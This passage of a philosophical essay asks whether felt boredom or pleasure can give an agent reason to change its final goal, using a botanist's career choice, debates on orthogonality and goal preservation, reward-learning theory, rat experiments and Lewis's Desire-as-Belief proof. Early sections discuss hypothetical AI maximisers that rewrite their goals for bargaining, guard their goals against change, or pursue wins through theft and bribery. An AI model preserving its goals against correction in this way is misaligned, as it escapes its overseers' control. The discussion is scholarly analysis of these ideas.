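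Most of the examples involve bargaining. An agent that wants someone's help may promise a reward, but once it has the help it no longer has any reason to keep the promise. If it visibly changes its utility function so that it hates breaking promises, others can trust it. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that has made itself find any share below $80 intolerable will probably get $80, unless the other has made the same change. A paperclip maximiser that expects enemies might even make itself detest green paperclips, so that its enemies would manufacture them to hurt it and thereby increase the number of paperclips.

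A series of such changes can take an agent far from its original goal. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both objects. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its tastes. They agree because, by their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser approved both changes and now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have protected itself during the first change by adding a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original goal, but this might have made it a less trustworthy ally.

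Marit would accept a similar bargain. Suppose a foundation will let her into a closed nature reserve every summer, but only if a reliable psychological test shows that she is devoted to teaching for its own sake. She would record 10 species there each summer as well as the 3 from her teaching post. That total of 13 is more than 12, so she would take the drug. If she could record only 6 species in the reserve, her total would be 9 and she would refuse.

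Her ratings of 2 and 9 make no difference to either decision. She would take the drug for 13 species even if she loathed teaching, and refuse it for 9 species even if she loved teaching more than anything else. The exceptions therefore don't help an agent who is moved by felt value. They give her a reason to change her goal only when the change yields more species, however teaching feels to her.

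Her feelings could still matter by affecting her count. If boredom made her overlook 2 species a year, she would have reason to get rid of it, because she could then record 14. But the sensible remedy would be to take a drug that made surveying pleasant, rather than to change her goal. As a maximiser of the count, she would treat the mismatch between her goal and her feelings as a fault in her feelings.

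Bostrom lists some exceptions that do not depend on bargaining. An agent might delete part of its utility function because that part takes a lot of storage and is unlikely ever to matter. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming someone motivated by compassion. His example of people who decide to have a child is closer to Marit's situation. They may not care much for children when they decide, but they expect to come to value the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that they may already want to be the kind of person who cares about someone in that way, or may want experiences and a social role that bring the new value with them. Marit could choose teaching on similar grounds if she already had a second final goal of having work that absorbs her.

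### Could the agent think its way out?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that this picture makes the agent implausibly narrow. They are responding to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an agent could have almost any final goal however intelligent it was. They accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end, but doubt it for general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on ends. For example, someone brought up with the goal of counting grains of sand could think about that goal and revise it.

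Müller and Cannon describe reflection as moving from a narrower frame to a wider one. An adult playing chess with a young child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and so let the child win. Omohundro's chess robot can also widen its frame, from chess moves to its electricity supply and the people who might unplug it. Müller and Cannon ask why it could widen its frame that far but no further. The theory allows an extremely intelligent Go program to think that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, but seems to rule out the thought that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find no principled reason why the program could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

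In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the agent can have all these thoughts. A proposition can be accessible in a weak sense, meaning the agent can consider whether it is true, or in a strong sense, meaning the agent can also conclude that it is. A very intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence will stop it from concluding that it is. Häggström thinks the same holds for ethical propositions if "better" means better by the agent's own goal. For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, the claim that killing people has negative utility is false when the killing doesn't affect the number of wins.

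If "better" has a meaning independent of the agent's current goal, the agent can consider another goal, and even agree that it is better, without being moved to adopt it. Suppose "better" means causing less suffering. The Go program may correctly conclude that sparing people is better in that sense and still have no reason to care. If "better" means feeling better, Marit can likewise agree that teaching is better than surveying, since she gave the ratings herself, without being moved to make it her goal.

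Häggström expects a superintelligent agent to reflect on its final goals at least sometimes. When it does, it will need a criterion for deciding which goal is best, and the only criterion it will have is its current goal. So he thinks reflection would rarely lead it to change its goal, except in special situations such as threats. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Hume's view that belief alone can't motivate. He argues that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them.

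This reply refutes the claim that intelligence alone must free an agent from its goal. But it assumes that the agent has no standard apart from that goal, which is part of what Müller and Cannon dispute. Häggström admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular here. He also says that most of it would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but does not rule this out. The philosopher Steve Petersen argues instead that an agent has to reason about its goals to make them coherent.

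Müller and Cannon's argument is stronger when applied to people, who do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. Häggström attributes this flexibility to confusion. In his view, people lack clear insight into their final goals, if they have any, so they try out various aims until one resonates. But then the goal-preservation argument may not describe people, because it concerns an agent with a single settled criterion, and someone still looking for one has no definite goal to preserve.

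### What felt value adds

In an internet forum discussion about a conscious paperclip maximiser, one participant thought that the agent would soon stop maximising paperclips if it could realise that its task was pointless and re-evaluate its goals. Another replied that people wonder about the meaning of life without any practical benefit, and that this wondering could weaken their urge to reproduce, but stronger imperatives override it. On this view, the maximiser could be miserable and still keep making paperclips.

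The two participants imagined agents with different motives. If felt value plays no part in Marit's choices, she can notice the mismatch and carry on. Her boredom would be just another fact she knows about surveying, like the rain. Her preferences would remain consistent, and boredom would change what she did only if it affected her count.

If felt value does affect how she ranks her options, her objective was never the species count alone. Teaching gives her 7 more points of felt value than surveying and 9 fewer species, so she will choose to teach if a point is worth more than 9/7 of a species to her. She doesn't need the drug for this, and her utility function does not change. She has reason to preserve the goal by which she actually ranks her options, which may not be the one she would state.

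The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a brilliant paperclip maximiser could not recognise that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström replied that an agent that did so never had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal was to maximise them until it found something worthier by some more fundamental measure. Miller and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about an agent that tampers with its own gauge of success, saying that we had misidentified its final goal.

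This may be the right description of some people, and perhaps of Marit. But whenever an agent reflects and drops its goal, a defender of the argument can say that a deeper goal was guiding it, so no case of reflection could ever count against the argument. The description is empty without independent evidence of the deeper goal, such as a record of Marit turning down dull surveys that offered only slightly more species. Alternatively, she might have been uncertain about her own utility function, and the boredom could have taught her something about it.

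Felt value might also change her goal even if it plays no part in her choices at first. Years of boredom might wear away her interest in the count without her ever deciding to give it up. A maximiser that foresaw this would have tried to prevent it, but Marit may not have foreseen it or been able to stop it. By the time she notices, she may already be judging the two posts by a different goal, so the argument that was once a reason to keep surveying would now be a reason to teach.

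## Whether felt experience is evidence of what is valuable

Several philosophers think Marit's boredom and absorption can show her what is worth pursuing, much as looking out of the window shows her what the weather is like. She can maximise the species count while treating her boredom as just another fact about surveying, but they think this overlooks what feelings are for. If they are right, she may have reason to revise her goal even though it gives no weight to how anything feels.

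### Pleasure as a kind of observation

Millgram (1993), in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, starts from the worry that desires may be arbitrary. People justify one desire by pointing to another until they reach one they can't justify, and if that one is arbitrary, so is everything that rests on it. Beliefs face a similar regress, but few people conclude that all beliefs are arbitrary, because some of them come from observation. Someone who opens the fridge and sees a carton of milk doesn't infer from other beliefs that the milk is there. Millgram argues that pleasure supports desires in the way that observation supports beliefs.

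His main example is an acquaintance called Michelle, who worked for a company that looks after plants in offices. One tree had lost almost all its leaves. Replacing plants was expensive, and she saw keeping that cost down as part of her job, so she pruned the tree, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone. The tree recovered, and she found this thrilling. She concluded that she liked the challenge of reviving living things, and that her next job would involve caring for them.

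Michelle had no interest in tending trees for its own sake when she began, but by the end she did, and she could give a reason for it. Millgram compares her reasoning to induction, because she went from one tree to a general conclusion about living things. By "pleasure" he means the feeling of being engaged by a task, so that even hard work seems almost easy. He doesn't regard it as a sensation, and he thinks people can have it without noticing. Displeasure is the feeling of having to force oneself to go on. Another acquaintance, Pat, waited tables in New York while trying to make a career as a dancer. She started each job with enthusiasm, soon came to hate it, fought with her boss and lost the job. She eventually took her constant crying as a sign that she was doing the wrong thing, and on the first day of another job she quit before taking an order.

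A hedonist will object that Michelle learned only what pleases her. Perhaps pleasure was her goal all along, and she chose to tend trees because she discovered that doing so produces it. Marit would likewise have discovered only that teaching pleases her more than surveying.

Millgram replies by comparing pleasure with conviction. People who investigate a question usually end up convinced of more things than when they started, but their aim was the truth, and the feeling of conviction guided them towards it. In the same way, pleasure guided Michelle to the judgement that tending trees was desirable, and she then cared about the trees. Millgram imagines someone who can't help believing well-groomed young men with attaché cases, and who seeks them out simply to acquire convictions. Once this person sees what they are doing, the convictions will be hard to keep. Similarly, Millgram thinks that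 if people pursued pleasure without caring whether its objects were desirable, their pleasures would come to seem hollow and soon stop being pleasures.

That last claim looks too strong, since people go on enjoying television programmes they consider worthless. Millgram could answer that these viewers find something desirable in the programmes, such as rest, but it is then hard to imagine a pleasure that would count against his claim.

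Millgram has a better argument against the hedonist's habit of explaining every change of aim by a deeper desire that stayed the same. Suppose someone sets out to buy a blender, decides on a food processor, and finally chooses an assortment of expensive spices. The hedonist might first say that the shopper really wanted a kitchen gadget, and later that he really wanted excitement in the kitchen. Each change of mind requires a more general desire, until the hedonist arrives at something like happiness. But people can't choose means to happiness before working out what their happiness would consist in, and Millgram thinks experiences like Michelle's help them do that.

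Millgram accepts that pleasure can mislead people, such as drug addicts. But he replies that eyesight can mislead too, as magic tricks show, and people still rely on it. He also considers the objection that people agree far less about what is pleasant than about what they see. He answers that different things are desirable for different people, so two people with different pleasures may both be right. To the objection that pleasures fade, he replies that the twentieth cup of milk is less desirable than the first, so someone who enjoys it less is judging it correctly.

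If Millgram is right, Marit's boredom is evidence, but it may not be evidence about her goal. He defines pleasure as a judgement about an object of present experience. On a survey, Marit experiences wet grass, a hand lens and a stack of forms. Her goal is a long record of species, and she can think that valuable without enjoying the work that produces it. Similarly, Millgram supports policies that he thinks are for the best, though he expects to see only their unfortunate side effects. So Marit's boredom counts directly against surveying as a way to spend a day and only weakly against the record. Her feelings when she adds a new species or reads through the finished list would be better evidence. If she doesn't enjoy those moments either, she has more reason to doubt that the list is worth having for its own sake.

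### Desires that can be mistaken

Peter Railton, in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), describes a law graduate who has long wanted to become a partner at a leading New York firm. She makes partner well ahead of schedule and finds she is still not satisfied. She says she has learned that this isn't the life she wants.

On the orthodox view, she has learned only facts. She wanted a satisfying life and falsely believed that a partnership would give her one. Desires can be satisfied or frustrated but not true or false, so her desire for a satisfying life contained nothing to correct. Railton thinks that experience can correct desires too. He describes a desire as a favourable feeling towards some prospect, which makes the person expect it to be satisfying or beneficial and motivates her to bring it about. The feeling then strengthens or weakens depending on whether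 experience meets that expectation. He gives belief the same structure, with confidence in place of the favourable feeling. A believer expects things to be a certain way, and her confidence falls if they turn out otherwise.

Railton claims Hume as an ally, although Hume denied that reason could judge ends. Hume wrote that people desire things out of proportion to their "real and intrinsic value". He observed that someone may be fully convinced that a distant good is greater than a trivial one close at hand, and still choose the trivial one. Her belief is correct, so the error must lie in her desire. He also observed that people stop valuing even excellent things once they are used to them, because they judge by comparison. Railton concludes that correcting a person's beliefs is not always enough to correct her desires.

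On Railton's account, boredom will weaken Marit's desire for a high count only if it disappoints an expectation that came with that desire. If she expected recording plants to be absorbing, each dull season should weaken the desire. If she expected only that later botanists would find the record useful, a dull season doesn't disappoint that expectation, and she would learn more by checking whether anyone consults the record.

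Carruthers argues in *Pleasure and Desire* that pleasure represents *adaptive value*, which is roughly how far something contributes to survival and reproduction. The accuracy of the feeling depends on that value. People experience pleasure simply as a quality that comes in degrees, but the information it carries about adaptive value explains its role in decisions and learning. On his account, desiring something means representing it in a way that has pleasure as a component. When Marit imagines a term of teaching, networks in her brain respond with some degree of pleasure, which becomes part of how she represents that term. Her representation can be correct or incorrect, as a belief can.

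Carruthers rejects the common view that a pleasure is just an experience one wants to continue. People take pleasure in completing an onerous task, and they rarely want it to go on. His own view explains how a feeling could be wrong, but only by the standard of what contributes to survival and reproduction. Marit may not care about that standard, because she wants to know whether surveying deserves her working life, and that may have little to do with whether it helps her survive or reproduce.

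### Reward signals as evidence of a hidden quantity

Another proposal comes from *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods for training programs to choose well through trial and error. Researchers also use it to model how animals and people learn. In the standard theory, the agent tries to obtain as much *reward* as possible over time. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, asks what reward corresponds to in people, and finds that it must be both a simple signal that updates the agent's estimates and what the agent is ultimately trying to get.

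One candidate is the *reward signal* that people innately receive from things like rich food and sex. This is simple enough to drive learning. But if people sought only the signal, they would value science and love merely as ways of triggering it, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggered it directly. The other candidate is achieving goals such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish. These goals are more plausible things to live for, but people acquire them, apparently by learning. That learning already requires a target, so the goals it produces can't supply one.

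In de Font-Reaulx's solution, *evidentialism*, reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity that he calls *basic value*. The mind estimates basic value from these signals and tries to obtain it rather than the signals themselves.

The estimates change by a rule called *temporal-difference learning*. In a common form, the rule is

V_new(s) = V_old(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V_old(s)].

Here V(s) is the estimated value of a situation s, r is the reward signal that follows it, and s′ is the next situation. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ is a discount factor, as in Everitt and colleagues' formulas. The bracketed expression is the difference between what the agent found and what it expected. De Font-Reaulx illustrates the rule with a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. He leaves out α and γ, which is equivalent to setting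 both to 1. If the sound starts with a value of 0 and the cheese gives a signal of 1, the difference is 1 and the value of the sound rises to 1. The next time, the mouse gets what it expected, so the value stays at 1.

Suppose Marit's ratings measure her reward signals, so a day of surveying gives a reward of 2 and a day of teaching gives 9. Let α be 0.5, and assume nothing of value follows after each day ends. She first expects surveying to be worth 8 and teaching 4.

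| Days of each | Estimate for surveying | Estimate for teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 7.75 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 8.375 |

After one day of each, teaching is already ahead. If she continued, the estimates would approach 2 and 9.

The standard theory and evidentialism agree about these numbers but differ on what the numbers estimate. In the standard theory, they predict future reward signals. De Font-Reaulx compares them with estimates of distance. Light from a hill produces a signal on the retina, and the brain uses it to estimate how far away the hill is. The estimate is about the hill, not the retina. Looking at the hill through binoculars changes the signal but not the distance to the hill.

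The drug from the previous section, which made everything feel like a 10, might tempt an agent who seeks felt value. For a rational evidentialist agent, taking it would be like trying to reach a hill by looking at it through binoculars, because a manufactured signal is misleading evidence of what is valuable. Evidentialism also explains how reflection can change what people want without any new signal. For example, De Font-Reaulx describes someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and then wants it less.

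The learning rule works even with unreliable signals if they are right on average. If an activity has a basic value of 5 and its signals vary evenly between 3 and 7, the errors tend to cancel out. But the rule fails if the signals are always wrong in the same direction. De Font-Reaulx's example is an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. Suppose a doughnut has a basic value of 2 and gives a signal of 9. The more doughnuts the agent eats, the closer its estimate will get to 9. Marit could have the same problem if her feelings in the classroom were a response to applause. Another ten years of teaching would not reveal the mistake unless she had some other source of evidence.

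De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, rather than as an objective fact about what is good. He imagines Kurt, who does everything for the sake of holiness. We could explain Kurt's behaviour completely even if nothing were holy. Evidentialism therefore leaves open whether anything makes our estimates of value accurate, and does not by itself establish *value realism*, the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitudes to them. It explains how Marit could treat her boredom as evidence, but it does not show that there is anything for her boredom to be evidence of.

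Evidentialism also changes how we describe Marit's goal. De Font-Reaulx thinks that every motive aims at basic value, so nothing else has final value outright. If so, the species count was never Marit's ultimate target, whatever she said. She estimated its value highly, and experience has lowered the estimate. This description fits if she was wrong about the count, but it would fit equally well if her values had changed. We would need independent evidence that her target had stayed the same, as we would for the deeper goals that Häggström attributes to agents who change their minds.

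There may also be more to a person's values than a response to reward signals. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that some values lie in how a person divides up her options. Her example is Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. Masha no longer believes in separating meat from dairy, but she still plans lunch by asking herself which of the two to have, and this affects what she eats. Marit may similarly plan her summers by asking which habitat to survey next. If so, she would learn a lot about whether she prefers bogs to meadows but very little about whether she should be surveying at all.

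### Explaining a feeling away

If feelings are evidence of what is valuable, people should sometimes discount them. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, by Wentworth and Lorell, describes how this might work, treating reward as evidence about values that people don't fully know they have. In its example, someone eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. Then he learns that they are ant larvae, pictures himself eating squirming insects, feels disgusted, and thinks less of escamoles. When he hears that they are very healthy, he raises his estimate without feeling anything new, because he already values health.

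Finally, he considers whether his disgust came from his values or from an automatic aversion to putting insects in his mouth. He knows he has the aversion, and it is enough to explain the disgust, so the disgust is weaker evidence about his values than it first seemed. He partly restores his earlier opinion of escamoles, though he may still feel some disgust when he eats them. Statisticians call this reasoning *explaining away*. For example, someone who sees a wet lawn may suspect rain, but will suspect it less on learning that the sprinkler was on.

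Marit could reason in the same way. If she surveyed only during two unusually wet summers, the weather may explain much of her boredom, and if she taught only small groups of keen volunteers, those groups may explain much of her absorption. An alternative explanation makes a feeling weaker evidence but rarely makes it worthless, because the feeling might have occurred anyway. Marit might have found the surveys dull in sunshine too.

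One objection to the whole approach is that people who are disappointed learn about the thing they tried, not about their values. Someone who expects to love escamoles and finds them dull has learned what escamoles taste like. It would be odd to add that he has discovered he disliked them all along. Similarly, Marit has learned what surveying is like. If she stops wanting to do it, either she wanted it because of a false belief about the work, or her values have changed.

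The objection is right that some of what people call learning about their values is ordinary learning about the world. Wentworth and Lorell's evidence against the objection is mostly that people say things like "I thought I wanted X", which sounds like a belief about a value that turned out to be false. But such remarks show only that people think of themselves as having values to discover. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge in a footnote that a reasoner can be confused enough to have beliefs about something that doesn't exist, such as where its dog is when it has no dog.

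The objection works less well for Michelle. She could have known exactly what each hour of reviving a tree involved and still not have known that she would care about it. She learned something about herself as much as about trees. It may have been what she was disposed to come to value rather than a value she already held. Marit's discovery could be of this kind, and it would matter to her decision even if she had no hidden values.

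### Pursuit and felt value in the laboratory

Psychologists have studied how closely the things animals work for match the things they would enjoy. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) began *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* with two experiments on a total of 32 rats. The rats alternated between days of thirst and days with unlimited water. Half tasted a flavoured sugary solution on thirsty days, and the other half tasted it on days with unlimited water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the same solution. Before the test, half of each group got unlimited water again. The lever produced nothing during the test, so the rats could rely only on what they had already learned.

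| When the rats first tasted the solution | State at the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Only the rats in the top row differed reliably from the rest. Rats that had tasted the solution only when thirsty kept working for it when they were no longer thirsty. But when the lever produced the solution again, the rats that were no longer thirsty pressed less than the thirsty ones, relative to how much they had pressed in training, so the drink was worth less to them. In another experiment, 36 rats learned to press a lever for one solution and pull a chain for another. After drinking their fill, they did less of whichever action had earned the solution they had previously tasted when not thirsty. Lopez and colleagues also report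 that Balleine had found the same pattern with hunger and food pellets.

These rats did not adjust their efforts to what the drink was now worth to them until they had the relevant experience. People can use descriptions and imagination as well as tasting, so the result may not apply directly to them. But it suggests one way Marit could have pursued the count for years after it stopped being rewarding. If she learned to love recording plants as a student, when every species was new to her, she might keep working for the next one without noticing that recording it now gives her much less pleasure.

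In Robinson and Berridge (2013), *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, rats pursued a signal for salt solution before they had ever experienced the solution as pleasant. Whenever a particular metal lever slid into the cage, accompanied by a sound, 12 rats received a squirt of the solution in the mouth. It was about three times as salty as seawater, and they found it disgusting. They learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected them with drugs that mimic the bodily signals of salt deficiency, a condition they had never been in. The next day the lever appeared without any salt, and the rats approached it at once, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. They showed no new interest in a lever that predicted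 nothing, and their interest in one that predicted sugar stayed the same.

Robinson and Berridge call this kind of pull *wanting*, and distinguish it from *liking*, which is pleasure in the thing itself. The rats wanted something connected with a taste they had never liked. But when they tasted the salt later that day, they licked their lips and paws as they would for something pleasant, about 40 times as much as before. So in this experiment, wanting matched the pleasure available at the time, though not past pleasure. Robinson and Berridge suggest that similar changes in the brain could make addicts want drugs they know to be unpleasant, but this experiment did not test that.

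The two sets of results seem to conflict, because the thirsty rats needed experience and the salt-deprived rats did not. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) offers an explanation. An animal can store a running estimate of how good something has been, as in temporal-difference learning. This estimate changes only with new experience, so if the salt-deprived rats had relied on it, the salt lever would have stayed repulsive. But an animal can also remember what a cue predicts, in this case a salty taste, and respond to that prediction according to its present bodily state, even if it has never enjoyed salt before. When an animal decides whether to perform a learned action, however, it may rely on its memory of how good the outcome was, which it can update only by tasting the outcome again.

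If Dayan and Berridge are right, the simple update rule cannot fully explain how feelings relate to value, because under that rule a negative estimate cannot become positive without a new reward signal. A change in circumstances could likewise draw Marit to teaching before she had ever enjoyed it. After five years alone in the field, the sight of a crowded classroom might attract her.

Later studies have complicated the biology without removing the distinction. Many researchers think the chemical messenger dopamine helps drive wanting by acting in a brain region called the nucleus accumbens. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that inactivating this region reduced animals' motivation for salt, but that blocking its dopamine receptors did not affect their salt appetite. So motivation for salt does not seem to depend on dopamine there, although other kinds of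 motivation may. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models salt appetite by adding a measure of bodily need to a reinforcement-learning agent, so that the same taste can be more or less rewarding depending on how far the body is from balance. Berridge notes more generally in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that food is more pleasant to people who are hungry, and warmth to people who are cold. This fits Millgram's reply about the twentieth cup of milk, because a feeling may accurately reflect what something is worth to someone now but be a poor guide to what it will be worth next year.

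### When to trust a feeling

The experiments and arguments suggest several checks Marit could make before relying on her ratings. The most basic is whether she has experienced what she is judging in circumstances like those she will be in. Lopez and colleagues' rats misjudged the drink because they had drunk it only when they were thirsty. If Marit has taught only for a fortnight at a time, as a break from fieldwork, her rating of 9 may not be a good guide to a teaching career.

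She should also allow for novelty. Hume's remark about habit implies that surveying might seem dull because she has done it for years, and teaching absorbing because she hasn't. It would be fairer to compare her tenth week of teaching with her tenth week of surveying than her first term of teaching with her fifteenth season of surveying. Repeated experience also helps to average out good and bad days, though it can't correct a feeling that is always wrong in the same direction.

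To judge whether her feeling is evidence of what is valuable, she needs to ask what else could have produced it. The cause could be wet weather, flattering pupils or depression, which can make almost anything seem pointless. If everything bores her at the moment, her boredom is weak evidence about surveying in particular. A feeling that persists when she removes the other likely causes is better evidence.

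Some judgements also take training. Millgram points out that the pleasure he takes in a painting can depend on knowing its merits, and that wine can become much more enjoyable with practice. A beginner's boredom with mosses may reflect only an inability to tell them apart. Marit is an expert, so we can't dismiss her boredom in this way. Her enjoyment of teaching may be less informed, because she could find a lesson absorbing without knowing that her pupils learned nothing from it.

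Each check requires Marit to judge a feeling by something other than that feeling. The man in Wentworth and Lorell's example could discount his disgust because he knew he had an automatic aversion to putting insects in his mouth. Someone with no other values or evidence could not tell an accurate feeling from a misleading one. An agent with a single explicit goal has this problem. If Marit uses only the species count to decide which feelings to trust, she will trust whichever ones help her record species.

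### What evolution shaped feelings to do

Even feelings that pass these checks may be poor evidence of what is valuable. People evolved their basic capacities for pleasure, boredom and disgust because these helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and this would have happened whether or not the things people enjoy are worth pursuing. Any match between feelings and value therefore looks like a coincidence, and Marit has no reason to assume it. Philosophers call this a *debunking* argument because it aims to undermine an attitude by explaining where it came from.

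If Carruthers is right that pleasure represents adaptive value, a feeling could be perfectly accurate and still fail to show that anything was worth doing. The taste for sugar was presumably useful when sugar was scarce, but it now leads people to overeat. Marit's love of teaching might similarly come from an ancient tendency to enjoy a group's attention.

Defenders of Millgram's analogy can point out that we trust our eyes even though evolution shaped them too. But evolution also explains why eyesight should be accurate. An animal that misjudges the distance to a cliff edge may fall off it, so evolution favours animals that judge distances correctly. It is much less clear that an animal would leave fewer descendants because it misjudged what made its life worthwhile. The analogy with distance is therefore weakest as a reason to think that felt experience is accurate about value, which is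 what Marit most needs it to show.

How serious this worry is depends on what makes things valuable. It is most serious for a realist, who thinks that Marit's feelings could be entirely wrong about what is worth devoting her life to. Someone who thinks that her own attitudes determine what is valuable for her can accept the whole evolutionary explanation of her feelings, because on that view there is no independent fact about value for them to get wrong. Whatever caused her feelings, they can help show what she cares about or would come to care about. Someone who treats boredom as evidence that a goal was never worth pursuing, whatever anyone thinks of it, has more to explain.

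A realist might reply that the argument would discredit too much. Evolution also influenced the capacities people use when they judge an activity worthwhile after calm reflection, and if that were enough to discredit a judgement, we could trust none of our views about value. Marit therefore can't escape the worry by ignoring her feelings, though this doesn't show that they are reliable. Her attachment to the species count may itself come partly from an inherited liking for collecting things, or from a wish to outdo other botanists. If such an origin is a reason to distrust the boredom that led her to question her goal, it is also a reason to distrust the goal.

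## Whether a belief about value can set a desire in decision theory

Suppose Marit decides that her boredom is good evidence and comes to believe that recording species is not especially good. We would expect her to want it less. But decision theory represents an agent's beliefs and desires with separate sets of numbers, and the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1988 and 1996 that a rational agent cannot keep the two matched in the most obvious way.

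Lewis was defending Hume's view of motivation, on which people act to satisfy their desires and use beliefs only to work out how. His opponents think that believing something to be good can be enough to make a rational person want it. He put their view in a precise form, the *Desire-as-Belief thesis*, which says that a rational agent desires something exactly to the degree that it believes the thing to be good. Let A be the proposition that Marit records 12 species next year, and let Å (pronounced "A-halo") be the proposition that A is good. If P stands for her probabilities and V for how desirable she finds things, the thesis is

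V(A) = P(Å).

In this simple version, things are either good or not good, and desirabilities run from 0 to 1. If Marit is 40% confident that recording 12 species would be good, she should desire it to degree 0.4.

### Lewis's proof

Lewis's simplest argument, as Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) set it out in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, needs one further assumption. *Invariance* says that learning that something is true does not change how desirable it is. This sounds harmless, since the news that Marit will get her 12 species doesn't seem to make them any better or worse. If V_A stands for her desirabilities after she learns A, the argument is as follows:

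1. By the thesis, V(A) = P(Å) before she learns A.
2. The thesis still holds after she learns A. Her new probability for Å is then its old probability given A, so V_A(A) = P(Å | A).
3. By Invariance, V_A(A) = V(A).
4. Therefore P(Å | A) = P(Å), which means that A and Å are independent.

Marit can satisfy this condition for a while, but ordinary learning can make her violate it. Her survey post has an even chance of losing its funding, so A has a probability of 0.5. Å has a probability of 0.4 and is independent of A. A senior botanist whom she trusts completely then tells her only that at least one of the two propositions is true.

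| Possibility | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| She records 12, and that is good | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| She records 12, and that is not good | 0.3 | 0.429 |
| She doesn't record 12, but it would be good | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| She doesn't record 12, and it would not be good | 0.3 | 0 |

The probability of Å has risen to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.571. But its probability given A is still 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Under the thesis, Marit should now desire the 12 species to degree 0.571. If she then learned that she would get them, she would have to lower this to 0.4, which would violate Invariance. She can't satisfy the thesis, Invariance and the rule for updating beliefs together, and Lewis concluded that the thesis was false.

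The botanist's message is strange. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, doubts that every proposition is one an agent could learn without learning anything else. Marit would also learn that the botanist had chosen to say this, and might infer something from that about the funding or the worth of the list. But more natural news can also link the two propositions. If she hears that a wise panel funds only surveys it considers worthwhile, getting the money would be a sign that the survey was worth doing, so A and Å would no longer be independent.

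### Whether learning that something is true changes its desirability

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance because it conflicts with the decision theory that Lewis was using, which came from Richard Jeffrey. Jeffrey's formula for desirability is

V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × V(A and Sᵢ),

where the Sᵢ are possibilities of which exactly one is true. The desirability of A is an average over the ways in which A might come about, weighted by how likely each of them is if A is true. On the usual interpretation, it measures how much the agent would welcome the news that A is true.

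Apply the formula to a tautology T, such as "Marit will record 12 species or she won't":

V(T) = V(A) × P(A) + V(not A) × P(not A).

A tautology gives no new information, so Jeffrey gave it a constant desirability, V(T), normally 0. As A becomes more certain, the second term shrinks and V(A) approaches V(T). Suppose Marit will record either 12 species or none, and she measures each outcome by how far it is above or below the number she expects.

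| Chance of 12 species | Desirability of 12 | Desirability of none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +6 | −6 |
| 0.9 | +1.2 | −10.8 |
| 1 | 0 | not defined |

This fits the idea of news value. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that someone who is almost certain to survive the day won't be excited to hear that they will, though they would be devastated to hear that they won't. They also cite Socrates, who says in Plato's *Symposium* that people desire only what they do not already have.

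Lewis had a separate argument for Invariance. He thought a complete description of a possible world would include the truth about what is good in that world. An agent could therefore value the world by following the description, whatever the agent believed about actual goodness. If pain were the only good and everyone were about to suffer forever, he said, he would have to call that outcome good. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a description would also have to specify how good it was that the description was true. Someone can accept that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting that there are further facts about how good it would be for rain to be good.

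Rejecting Invariance may achieve less than it seems to. In each of the first two rows of the table, 12 species is better than none by exactly 12, and only the zero point moves. If Marit kept the zero point fixed at no species, 12 species would always be worth 12 to her, and the value of the tautology would rise instead, from 6 to 10.8 to 12. Invariance would then hold. Williams sets out Lewis's proof in this way, keeping the utility of every complete outcome constant. Stefánsson observes in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* that Jeffrey himself accepted a thesis that implies Invariance, even though the thesis is incompatible with other assumptions of decision theory. The choice of zero point is arbitrary, so it would be surprising if that choice determined whether a belief about value can set a desire.

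### Keeping facts and values apart

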